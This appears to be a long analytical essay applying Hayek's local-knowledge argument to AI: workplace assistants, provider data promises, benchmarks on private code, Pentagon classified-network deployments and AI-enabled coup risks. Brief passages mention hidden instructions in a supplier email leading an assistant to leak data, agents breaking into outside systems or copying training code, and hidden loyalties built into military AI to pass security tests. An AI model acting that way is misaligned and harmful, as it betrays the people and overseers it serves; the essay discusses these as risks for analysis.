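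Hayek argued that a panel of experts would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", even if it had the best scientific knowledge. His examples are a machine that isn't fully used, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and the empty holds of tramp steamers, which a shipper earns his living by filling. He thought knowing such facts was as useful to society as knowing better techniques.

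Most knowledge of this kind goes unpublished because nobody has a reason to publish it, and it changes before anyone could. Few people deliberately keep it secret, though the shipper may keep quiet about a half-empty steamer. This knowledge is missing from training data for much the same reason as private messages.

Hayek gave two reasons why a central board could not simply collect the facts. The first is that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so the board would always be working from old reports. The second is that the board would have to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. For instance, a table might show 400 lathes in a region without showing that one of them is free on Thursday. Hayek concluded that many decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

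The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices conveyed most of it. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Users of tin don't need to know which. The price rises, they use less, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know the cause.

Prices give an AI system the same limited information they give everyone else. If a manufacturer has secretly designed a battery that needs a lot of tin and has begun buying it, the rising price might show that somebody wants tin, but it would not reveal the battery.

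Inside a company, there are often no prices to convey what individual employees know. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to software firms and gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off. Managers know who the users are and what the law requires, but they don't know about the cache. Together they have the facts needed to recognize a privacy problem, but none of them sees it. An AI system that could search both the code and the privacy policy might detect the conflict if someone asked it to check.

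### Whether AI can gather local knowledge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument similar to Hayek's. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Much of the knowledge a company needs to use AI well is unwritten, so developers cannot train on it in advance. Companies are also reluctant to share sensitive data, so each may have to learn separately what its competitors already know. In his slides on the work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. He warns that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

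*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) claims that AI weakens Hayek's argument because AI can turn what a local manager knows into data that headquarters can copy, and lets headquarters process far more data than any group of people could.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. The question is whether she or headquarters should own the café, since ownership affects how much she gains from that effort. Two numbers matter most:

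- λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of her effort when headquarters controls both cafés. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- α is the share of that value she could still earn on her own, without headquarters.

The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add to the business if the parties joined one at a time, taken over every possible order. With three parties there are six orders. The manager joins before headquarters in three of them, after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and last in two.

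Let v be the extra value of her effort when she works with headquarters and one café. If she owns the café, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is v/6 + αv/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, it is λv/6. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' incentive to invest is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall above this threshold. If the manager could earn 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable.

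This assumes that headquarters can use what she knows. If the knowledge stays in her head, a second café doesn't increase what headquarters can do with her, and central ownership only weakens her incentive to learn. This is the case Hayek described, and in the model local ownership is better. AI reverses the result if it can extract her knowledge, for example from sales records or transcripts of her conversations with customers.

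The capacity of headquarters matters too. If it oversees N cafés but can process information from only K of them, and the managers are otherwise alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there are 100 cafés, headquarters can process 20 of them and α is 0.2, λ would have to exceed about 6. If AI let headquarters process all 100, the threshold would fall to about 1.2.

The model describes what would happen if AI could gather local knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much AI can gather. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from technology that predates language models. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and decisions about what each store stocked moved from local to central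 managers. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007, though cheaper transport and bulk buying could explain some of that fall.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will resist collection. Models do worst on rare cases with little data, and a person in the room can read a face or a tone of voice. They expect these exceptions to shrink. (In Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's 2025 slides on the paper, Hitzig lists OpenAI as an affiliation alongside Harvard.)

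Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has unwritten knowledge too. In a restaurant franchise, the local procedures are already in a manual, while skill in marketing and managing suppliers is at headquarters. If AI makes that skill widely available, a franchisee could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchiser. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this can happen, but think headquarters will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot. The disagreement is then about whose knowledge AI copies more easily, and whether everyone can get a capable model or only large firms can.

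Some recent theory partly supports Hayek. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work out a local problem for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, so shared knowledge may suffer if AI agents do that work instead. In a company, staff who stop investigating problems may also stop writing the notes that the AI system depends on.

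It is hard to build a fair simulation comparing central planning with markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports that a computer planner beat two simulated markets in every world tested, but Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner uses a table showing what each industry needs from every other, and Hayek's objection to central planning was that nobody would have such a table. The simulated firms do not use the table, and in a typical world about 41% of the sectors have no firm at all.

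### One question through a workplace assistant

A workplace assistant is a chatbot connected to a company's own systems. One example is ChatGPT's "company knowledge" feature, which connects the chatbot to services such as Slack and Google Drive. OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes private ways of sharing data, mentions this feature in its post *No, AI hasn't run out of data*.

Suppose an estimator at the shipyard bidding for a ferry contract asks her AI assistant, "What did we pay for hull steel on the last ferry, and has the supplier changed its price since?" Products differ in detail, but they usually follow these steps.

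She has already signed in, so the software can identify her and check which files she may open. A model turns her question into several searches, perhaps one for the old purchase order and another for recent emails from the supplier. The search software looks for matching words and for passages with a similar meaning, so it can find a message about "plate" that never mentions steel.

The search software should drop anything the user isn't allowed to read. If only the board can open the finance director's memo proposing a change of suppliers, the model should never receive that memo when answering anyone else. Enforcing this in the search software is much safer than giving the model the memo and instructing it not to reveal the contents.

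The passages that remain go into the model's context along with her question. The model may run another search, for example if the purchase order mentions a later amendment. It then writes an answer, usually with links to the documents so that she can check the figures.

Her question and the answer normally stay in her chat history. The company may keep its own copy for audits or lawsuits, and the provider may keep one temporarily to detect misuse. Some assistants also save notes for later conversations. Storing these records does not change the model's parameters. If a colleague asks the same question tomorrow, the system has to search again, using his permissions instead of hers.

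An AI assistant with the same file access as the employee using it can find roughly what she could have found herself with unlimited time. This can be a large change, because staff can often open far more files than they ever look for. A salary spreadsheet carelessly shared with the whole company may have been safe for years only because nobody knew where it was. American judges called this kind of protection "practical obscurity" when discussing scattered court records, and a good search tool removes it. A supplier's email could also contain hidden instructions to the model, and a badly protected assistant might follow them and send confidential figures back.

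The assistant also cannot find information that nobody recorded. If the supplier's sales manager promised a discount over lunch, the files will still show the old price, and the assistant will give the wrong price even though it links to the right file.

### What providers may do with the data

An AI system can search a company's files to answer an employee's question without being trained on them. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all promised business customers not to train their general models on those customers' data by default.

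The promises differ mainly in their scope and exceptions. OpenAI's promise covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the API through which other companies' software uses its models, but customers can choose to share data. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customers' content, except what they volunteer by sending feedback. Google promises not to train models for others on the files of organisations that use its Workspace office software unless they give permission, but it has kept the right to learn from the free version of its developer service. Microsoft says it does not train its underlying models on users' questions to its Copilot assistant, the answers, or the files that Copilot reads.

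These promises do not cover personal accounts, whose conversations may end up in training data. If an estimator pastes the shipyard's bid into her own account at home, the company's contract does not protect that copy, even if she uses the same model at work.

A provider that promises not to train on a company's data may still store it. Stored copies can leak, and outsiders cannot easily check what a provider does with them. Companies with especially sensitive data can ask the provider to store it for less time, or run a model on machines they control. OpenMined quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, on his firm's move towards this sort of "secure private deployment".

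The terms matter beyond any one customer because a provider may serve both the shipyard and its rival, perhaps handling their bids on the same day with the same model. Each bid is in a separate session, so the model never works with the two together. Only contracts, software and the provider's interest in keeping its customers maintain that separation. A provider that broke its promises, or an intruder in its systems, could see the secrets of thousands of companies at once, which no industrial spy in the Stasi's log could do.

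### Buying and recording office work

Developers who want to train on office work therefore have to get it another way, and some buy it. The material sold includes the emails and chat logs of failed startups, as well as companies' code. In 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, bought private codebases from startups to build a test of programming ability.

Other AI developers pay professionals to produce such data, as OpenAI reported in its 2026 training summary, or collect it from their own staff's use of internal models, as Anthropic reported the same year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention research on learning from experts' eye movements and transcripts of their work.

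A contract shows the price that two firms agreed on, but a recording of the purchasing manager's screen also shows that she checked the supplier's accounts, rewrote one clause four times and left the rest alone. A model trained on many such recordings could learn some of her judgment, which she may never have put into words. This is the best current reason to think that AI can acquire more tacit knowledge than Hayek's followers expect. The argument is weaker for a welder, whose skill mostly wouldn't appear in a screen recording.

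A company that supplies the recordings risks having its habits end up in a product its competitors can buy. The five drug companies avoided this by keeping joint ownership of the model they trained. An ordinary seller of office records gets a fee and loses control over how the records are used.

### How well models work on private code

Access to private files is useful only if a model can work with them. This is easiest to test in software, because a computer can check whether the finished program runs correctly.

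*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Scale AI built with the startups' code. Each task comes from a real change to a program. The model receives the code as it was before the change, a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and has to edit the code. It passes if, after its edits, the program's tests that failed before now succeed and those that already succeeded still do. The original programmers' solutions averaged 107 lines across four files.

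Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and come from 11 open-source projects, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI keeps another 858 back to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that models solved:

| Model | Public tasks | Public tasks, $2 limit per task | Startups' private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
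| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | not given | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 4.9% | 3.6% |

GPT-5's score falls by 26 points between the first column and the last, which covers private code. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the private runs may have had the $2 limit. Deng and colleagues do not say whether they did, but in their conclusion they still give 23% as the best models' success rate, which fits the limited runs and not the 40-odd percent in their main table. If the private runs were limited too, GPT-5's fall is about 10 points and Opus 4.1's about 5.

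A fall of 10 points across so many tasks would be unlikely to occur by chance if the tasks were independent, but they are grouped by project. In some public projects, every model failed more than 90% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved over half. The comparison covers only 11 public projects and 18 from startups, so the startups' programs may just have been harder.

The more interesting explanation is that models may have seen the public projects, and even the solutions, in training. Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this by choosing projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected the licences to discourage AI developers from training on the code, but this is a guess, since a crawler can copy such code as easily as any other.

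In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiarity on SWE-bench Verified, an older test that also uses public code. They disguised the programs without changing what the code does, for example by renaming a component from QuerySet to LedgerSuite. They also reworded the task descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. The share of tasks solved then fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested.

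To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to follow, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release, whose solutions the models could not have seen. The disguise did not lower the success rate on these tasks, though the models did more work to reach it. Much of the loss on the older tasks therefore seems to have occurred because the disguise made it harder for the models to use their memory of those tasks. In a separate trial, the models recalled specific details they had not been shown for more than 65% of the older tasks, and parts of the actual solution or its tests for more than 18%.

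If the same holds for startup code, a model that hasn't seen the code before will spend longer exploring it, but may be nearly as good at the programming itself. The models used more than 80% of their extra steps on the disguised programs to explore the code. Three of the four models were small, cheap versions, so larger ones may explore more efficiently.

Another result from SWE-Bench Pro bears more directly on Hayek's argument. When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and left only the problem description, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. One task was to make a book catalogue look up missing details on Google Books. Under the written requirements, the program had to record a warning and skip the book if Google returned more than one match. A competent programmer who hadn't seen the requirements might reasonably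 have used the first match and failed the task.

Deng and colleagues regard such failures as a fault in the tests, which reject solutions that are good but different. In a company, though, the difference often matters, because other people's code relies on the team's choice. The model could have access to all the project's code and still lack this information, so someone who knew what the team wanted had to write it down.

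These scores are a year old, and models have improved quickly. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on the public tasks in OpenAI's own test set-up. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, GPT-5's 41.8% would mean it solved about 60% of the valid tasks. But a faulty test can also accept a bad solution, so GPT-5's true score could be higher or lower than 41.8%. Outsiders cannot check the startups' tasks for similar faults because Scale AI has no right to publish the code.

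### AI developers' own secrets

The private files that matter most to the balance of power between AI developers are the developers' own. Their trade secrets include training code, the mix of training data, the results of thousands of experiments and the list of ideas that failed. These are largely objective secrets, because rivals could rediscover most of them by running the experiments themselves. But the experiments are expensive, and a lead of a few months may be worth a lot.

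AI systems already work with these secrets every day. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main programs in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. A model needs to read the surrounding code to make useful changes to a program, so if these figures are roughly right, Claude has had much of Anthropic's private code in its context. To lead a research task, it would also need access to earlier results and the researchers' aims.

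Both figures come from Anthropic, which benefits commercially when people believe its models can do such work. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of its share of the thinking. An engineer might spend two days deciding on a change and then have Claude write the 500 lines in ten minutes. The 26% is even harder to interpret, because it depends on what counts as leading and on how Anthropic weighs a large project against a small one. People supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate that work.

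Even so, an AI developer comes closer than most companies to the conditions in which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to absorb local knowledge. Its staff do nearly all their work on computers, and their code, experiment logs and chat messages record much of what they know. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also smaller, because the developer doesn't have to trust an outside provider with its files and can train its next model on its staff's work without another company's permission. Experienced researchers' judgment about which idea to try next probably remains unwritten.

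An AI developer has good reason to keep its most valuable secrets out of the training data of any model it sells. It can instead provide them to the model in context, or train a separate version for internal use only. The public model may then have much less information about how to build an AI system than the internal one, even if the two are otherwise identical.

This access is also a security risk. Agents have already broken into outside systems, and one that can read the training code might copy it somewhere it shouldn't. Developers can limit the damage by giving each agent only the files its task requires, but an agent with fewer files will be less useful for research.

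Claude has access to Anthropic's code but not to OpenAI's or Google's. If each developer's models speed up its research by about the same amount, all the developers will advance faster, but none will gain on the others. A developer would pull ahead only if it had models that were better at the work, had more computing power for experiments, or gave its models access to more of what its staff know.

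## AI systems on classified government networks

AI developers let their models read company secrets, and some also supply models for government networks that hold state secrets. Most public information about this comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has put several companies' models on its classified networks and has discussed training models on classified data.

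### From one supplier to eight

Claude reached the military's classified networks through Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software and servers, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only in unclassified systems.

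German says more cautiously that Claude was "among the only" models approved. Microsoft also put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies in 2024, so Claude was probably not the only such model across the whole government. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake.

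Michael told technology executives at the White House on 10 February that the military wanted advanced models on both its unclassified and classified systems, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. OpenAI agreed on 27 February to deploy its models on the classified network, and xAI had reached an agreement by March. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) includes the OpenAI chief executive's account of his company's agreement.

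On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection on classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approvals cover Impact Level 6, the category for secret networks, and Impact Level 7, an informal label for systems that hold the most sensitive material. Some of the companies were still finalising the details, and the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available.

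The military was also admitting new suppliers faster. Newer AI companies told Reuters that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

A model on a secure network can't necessarily read everything there. One American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that takes four hours on government systems could be done in twenty minutes with Claude at home. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's unclassified chatbot platform, could not open the official's inbox or run agents. Models seem to have much better access to data in Maven, Palantir's software for combining battlefield information. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that American commanders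 had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The following dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

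That period ended on 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all work in Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Staff and contractors had earlier told Reuters that they thought Claude was better and were reluctant to give it up. Both accounts report opinions rather than test results, and Michael had written the memorandum that supplied most of the department's reasons for excluding Claude.

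Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law that covers the risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

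The Washington judges had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model inside somebody else's secure network. Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. Both points can be true, because a developer's earlier training still influences what a copy on a sealed network refuses to do, even if the developer can't alter or observe that copy.

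The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception rather than at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or be labelled a national security threat.

### Reading secrets and training on them

The models on these networks have so far read secrets in their context, much as a workplace assistant reads a company's files. German gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. She can find out how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf because the documents she is cleared to search include recent reports on naval deployments. The system can't give her the names of American spies in China, because they appear in neither those documents nor the model's training data.

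The reports stay in the library, and an administrator can withdraw one by deleting it there and from the search index. If the analyst changes jobs, an administrator can change her permissions, so her next search will cover different documents.

Training on the same reports would change the model's parameters. Each report would slightly alter a great many of them, and thousands of other documents would alter the same ones, so nobody could find and delete the numbers that hold one spy's name. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods to suppress particular knowledge, but others have often recovered what these methods were supposed to remove. The surest remedy is to retrain without the report, starting from a copy of the model saved before the original training.

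If a model is trained on a classified report, anyone who can query the model might extract a name from that report, including people who never had access to the report itself. Someone who stole a copy of the model's parameters could query it for as long as they liked, without any access rules.

Intelligence agencies limit this kind of exposure by giving people only the secrets they need for their work. A file server can enforce the rule because each document has a label and each reader has a set of permissions, and software compares the two. Parameters have no such labels. When a trained model writes a sentence about China, the software cannot tell which reports contributed to it, so it cannot check whether the reader was cleared for them. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German. (Raymond runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval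 systems, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative.)

Developers could train the model to refuse questions whose answers a user isn't cleared to see. The secrets would still be in the parameters, though, and refusals sometimes fail. If refusals failed once in 100,000 attempts and users asked a million forbidden questions a year, the model would reveal secrets about ten times a year. A filter on the answers would catch some of these leaks, but it might block a spy's name and miss a description that identifies him.

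A separate model for each combination of permissions would be safer, but ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of one or more. Most would never occur, but even fifty models would be expensive to train and keep current. A cheaper method is to train a small add-on to the model for each compartment and load only those that the user is cleared for. However, each compartment would need enough data to justify its own add-on, and add-ons trained separately may not work well together. The department could also restrict the model to people cleared for everything in it, which is simple and secure but leaves few users.

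According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the danger from a military version of a model would mostly be inside the government. The public would never see the model, but if the whole Defense Department shared it, staff could get information above their clearance.

Retrieval can also fail, because it depends on correct labels. If somebody labels a secret report too low, the search software will show it to people who should not see it. In August 2026 the Air Force said that its officials classify documents with outdated programs, which contribute to high error rates and frequent overclassification. On 5 October the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI tools that help classify and declassify documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues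 DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that a limited version is due within 180 days. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which no assistant can search until someone scans them.

Even if every document were labeled correctly, an assistant could combine ten documents that an analyst is allowed to read and give her a conclusion that she is not allowed to see. American rules let officials classify a compilation of individually harmless facts, but the software would have to detect when it had produced such a compilation.

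### Plans to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Its sources were an unnamed defence official and two people familiar with how such work is done. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces part of the report. For training, a copy of the model would be paired with the data in a data centre approved for secret government projects. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would first test how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

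The official expected training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. It would probably help most with lasting patterns, such as the sound of a type of submarine or the format and jargon of intelligence reports. A military model would still need retrieval to give a ship's current position, because a position in the training data would be out of date before the training finished.

As of November 2026, no public evidence confirms that any company has trained a language model on American classified data. The closest evidence is in contracts that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing the Pentagon. One version of OpenAI's contract called for "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this version was a draft and that it rejected the wording about refusals. The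 Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

OpenAI's 27 February agreement, which covers the classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning on secrets, fine-tuning on unclassified military examples, or just changing the model's instructions. The heading shows that the two sides planned special versions of OpenAI's models, but not what data would go into them.

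The companies were already due to receive some sensitive information through their work with the Pentagon. The contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, let the Pentagon brief them on military missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. The companies could also receive sets of test questions based on military tasks. OpenAI's February agreement allows its engineers to work inside combat commands (The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026)). Engineers who learn there what the military needs can use that knowledge to improve a later model without training it on secret documents.

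Under the reported plan, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with the right clearance would see it only in rare cases. It is unclear from the published accounts who would own the resulting model. Its parameters would combine the company's original work, which may have cost billions of dollars, with whatever the training extracted from government secrets. The company presumably could not take the trained copy away, because the parameters might reveal those secrets. The government might still need the company's permission to modify the model or give it to another contractor.

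American procurement rules usually divide rights in software according to who paid to develop it, which poorly suits a model made this way. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring such rights is conflicted. Open models would avoid some of the difficulty. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are part of the May agreements. The department could train its own copy of one and keep the result, though it would give up any advantage the best closed models have.

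### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy, which runs the American national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, has its own programme called the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the department to build a platform that connects its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and automated laboratories, and to use them to train scientific models and AI agents. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

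Much of this data is unpublished because nobody prepared it for outsiders. A laboratory may have decades of measurements from fusion experiments or failed alloys in formats that only its own staff understand. These records describe nature, so what a model learns from them could stay true for years. Genesis could therefore fill gaps like the one left by the drug companies' protein structures, with much less danger than training on war plans.

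The order requires the platform to follow the rules on classification, privacy and export control, and the department has to vet outside users before they get access, so not everyone who joins can see the laboratories' secrets. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, protects Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. People need both a special clearance and a reason to see it.

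Restricted Data is unusual because the law treats it as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing a secret document. Lawyers call this "born secret". Under a literal reading of the rule, a commercial model that derived a workable bomb design from published physics would have produced Restricted Data. Courts have never fully settled whether the government can enforce this. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb largely from open sources, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

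The three nuclear weapons laboratories had begun using commercial models before Genesis. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three. The public announcements describe scientists using the model for research, but do not show that OpenAI or anyone else trained it on weapons data.

### Britain and China

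Britain has published much less than the United States about which models run on its secret networks. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that the three main British intelligence agencies had hired Amazon Web Services to host top-secret material, partly so they could make more use of AI. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to give the Ministry of Defence a secure cloud separated from the public internet. Both contracts would make it easier to run a language model on secret files. There seems to be no reliable public account of which models process British secrets today, or whether anyone has trained one on them.

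Evidence about China comes mainly from research papers, patents and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt an early version of Meta's open Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. The report did not show that those records were secret. In 2025 Reuters found military purchasing notices that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

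In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Chinese military research academy had filed a patent application that proposed training a large model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The application shows that someone in the Chinese military wants to do what the Pentagon is discussing, but not that anyone has done it, since people can apply for patents on systems they never build. The public has no reliable information about which secret files Chinese military models can read or how well the models work. The Intercept had to sue to get heavily censored American contracts, and no journalist could get the Chinese ones that way.

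### Whether secret access could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse. Once AI systems can do these jobs, plotters no longer need their cooperation.

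Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run many copies at once and gradually increase their power until nobody could stop them.

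Access to classified material would make exclusive control of AI systems on government networks more useful. Suppose a defence minister wants to know which army units could reach the capital within six hours, and which of their commanders have debts or secrets that would make them easy to blackmail. Movement orders and security-clearance files contain much of the answer. The minister could ask for these documents today, but several people would have to collect them, and one of those people might become suspicious and warn somebody. An AI system connected to all the files could answer in minutes without involving anyone else.

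Compartmentalisation makes classified files harder to search by spreading them among offices with separate rules. A single model trained on many compartments would remove that obstacle for whoever controlled it. The ability to combine scattered data also worries people who fear mass surveillance. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) mentions experts' long-standing warnings about what advanced AI could do with such data, even when each piece is harmless individually.

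But knowing where the tanks are does not make their crews obey. The advance warning Freyberg received did not save Crete, and a minister with perfect files would still need people to make arrests and occupy buildings, as long as people do that work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about future AI that could replace those people, so this objection only limits when the danger could arise. The files may also reveal less than a plotter hopes, because officers seldom write down whether they would obey an order to fire on a crowd, and many do not know until they receive one.

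Buying AI for critical government systems from several independent companies is another possible safeguard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend it, and the Pentagon now does it, though its stated reason is to avoid depending on one supplier. This should help if one developer builds a hidden loyalty into its system, because the other companies' systems would not share it. It helps much less against a plot from inside the government, since all eight suppliers' systems would serve the same chain of command.

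A model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power could restore some of the protection that reluctant officials provide. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" would not itself prevent such refusals, because a coup is unlawful. But a model that very rarely refuses might help a user who simply claimed legal authority. Refusals also raise a problem, because a company that decides what a military model will refuse gains some control over the military. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is critical of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private corporations make decisions in war that belong to the state.

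Computers can also make plots easier to detect. A minister's private conversation with an aide may leave no record, but a secure network can log every question he asks an AI system, and another system could check the logs for searches like the one about the capital. This works only if someone he cannot dismiss reads the results. German reports that secure assistants often delete questions and answers when a session ends, which protects the secrets but destroys the evidence. OpenAI's February agreement has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the contract, so the public cannot tell who oversees the system.
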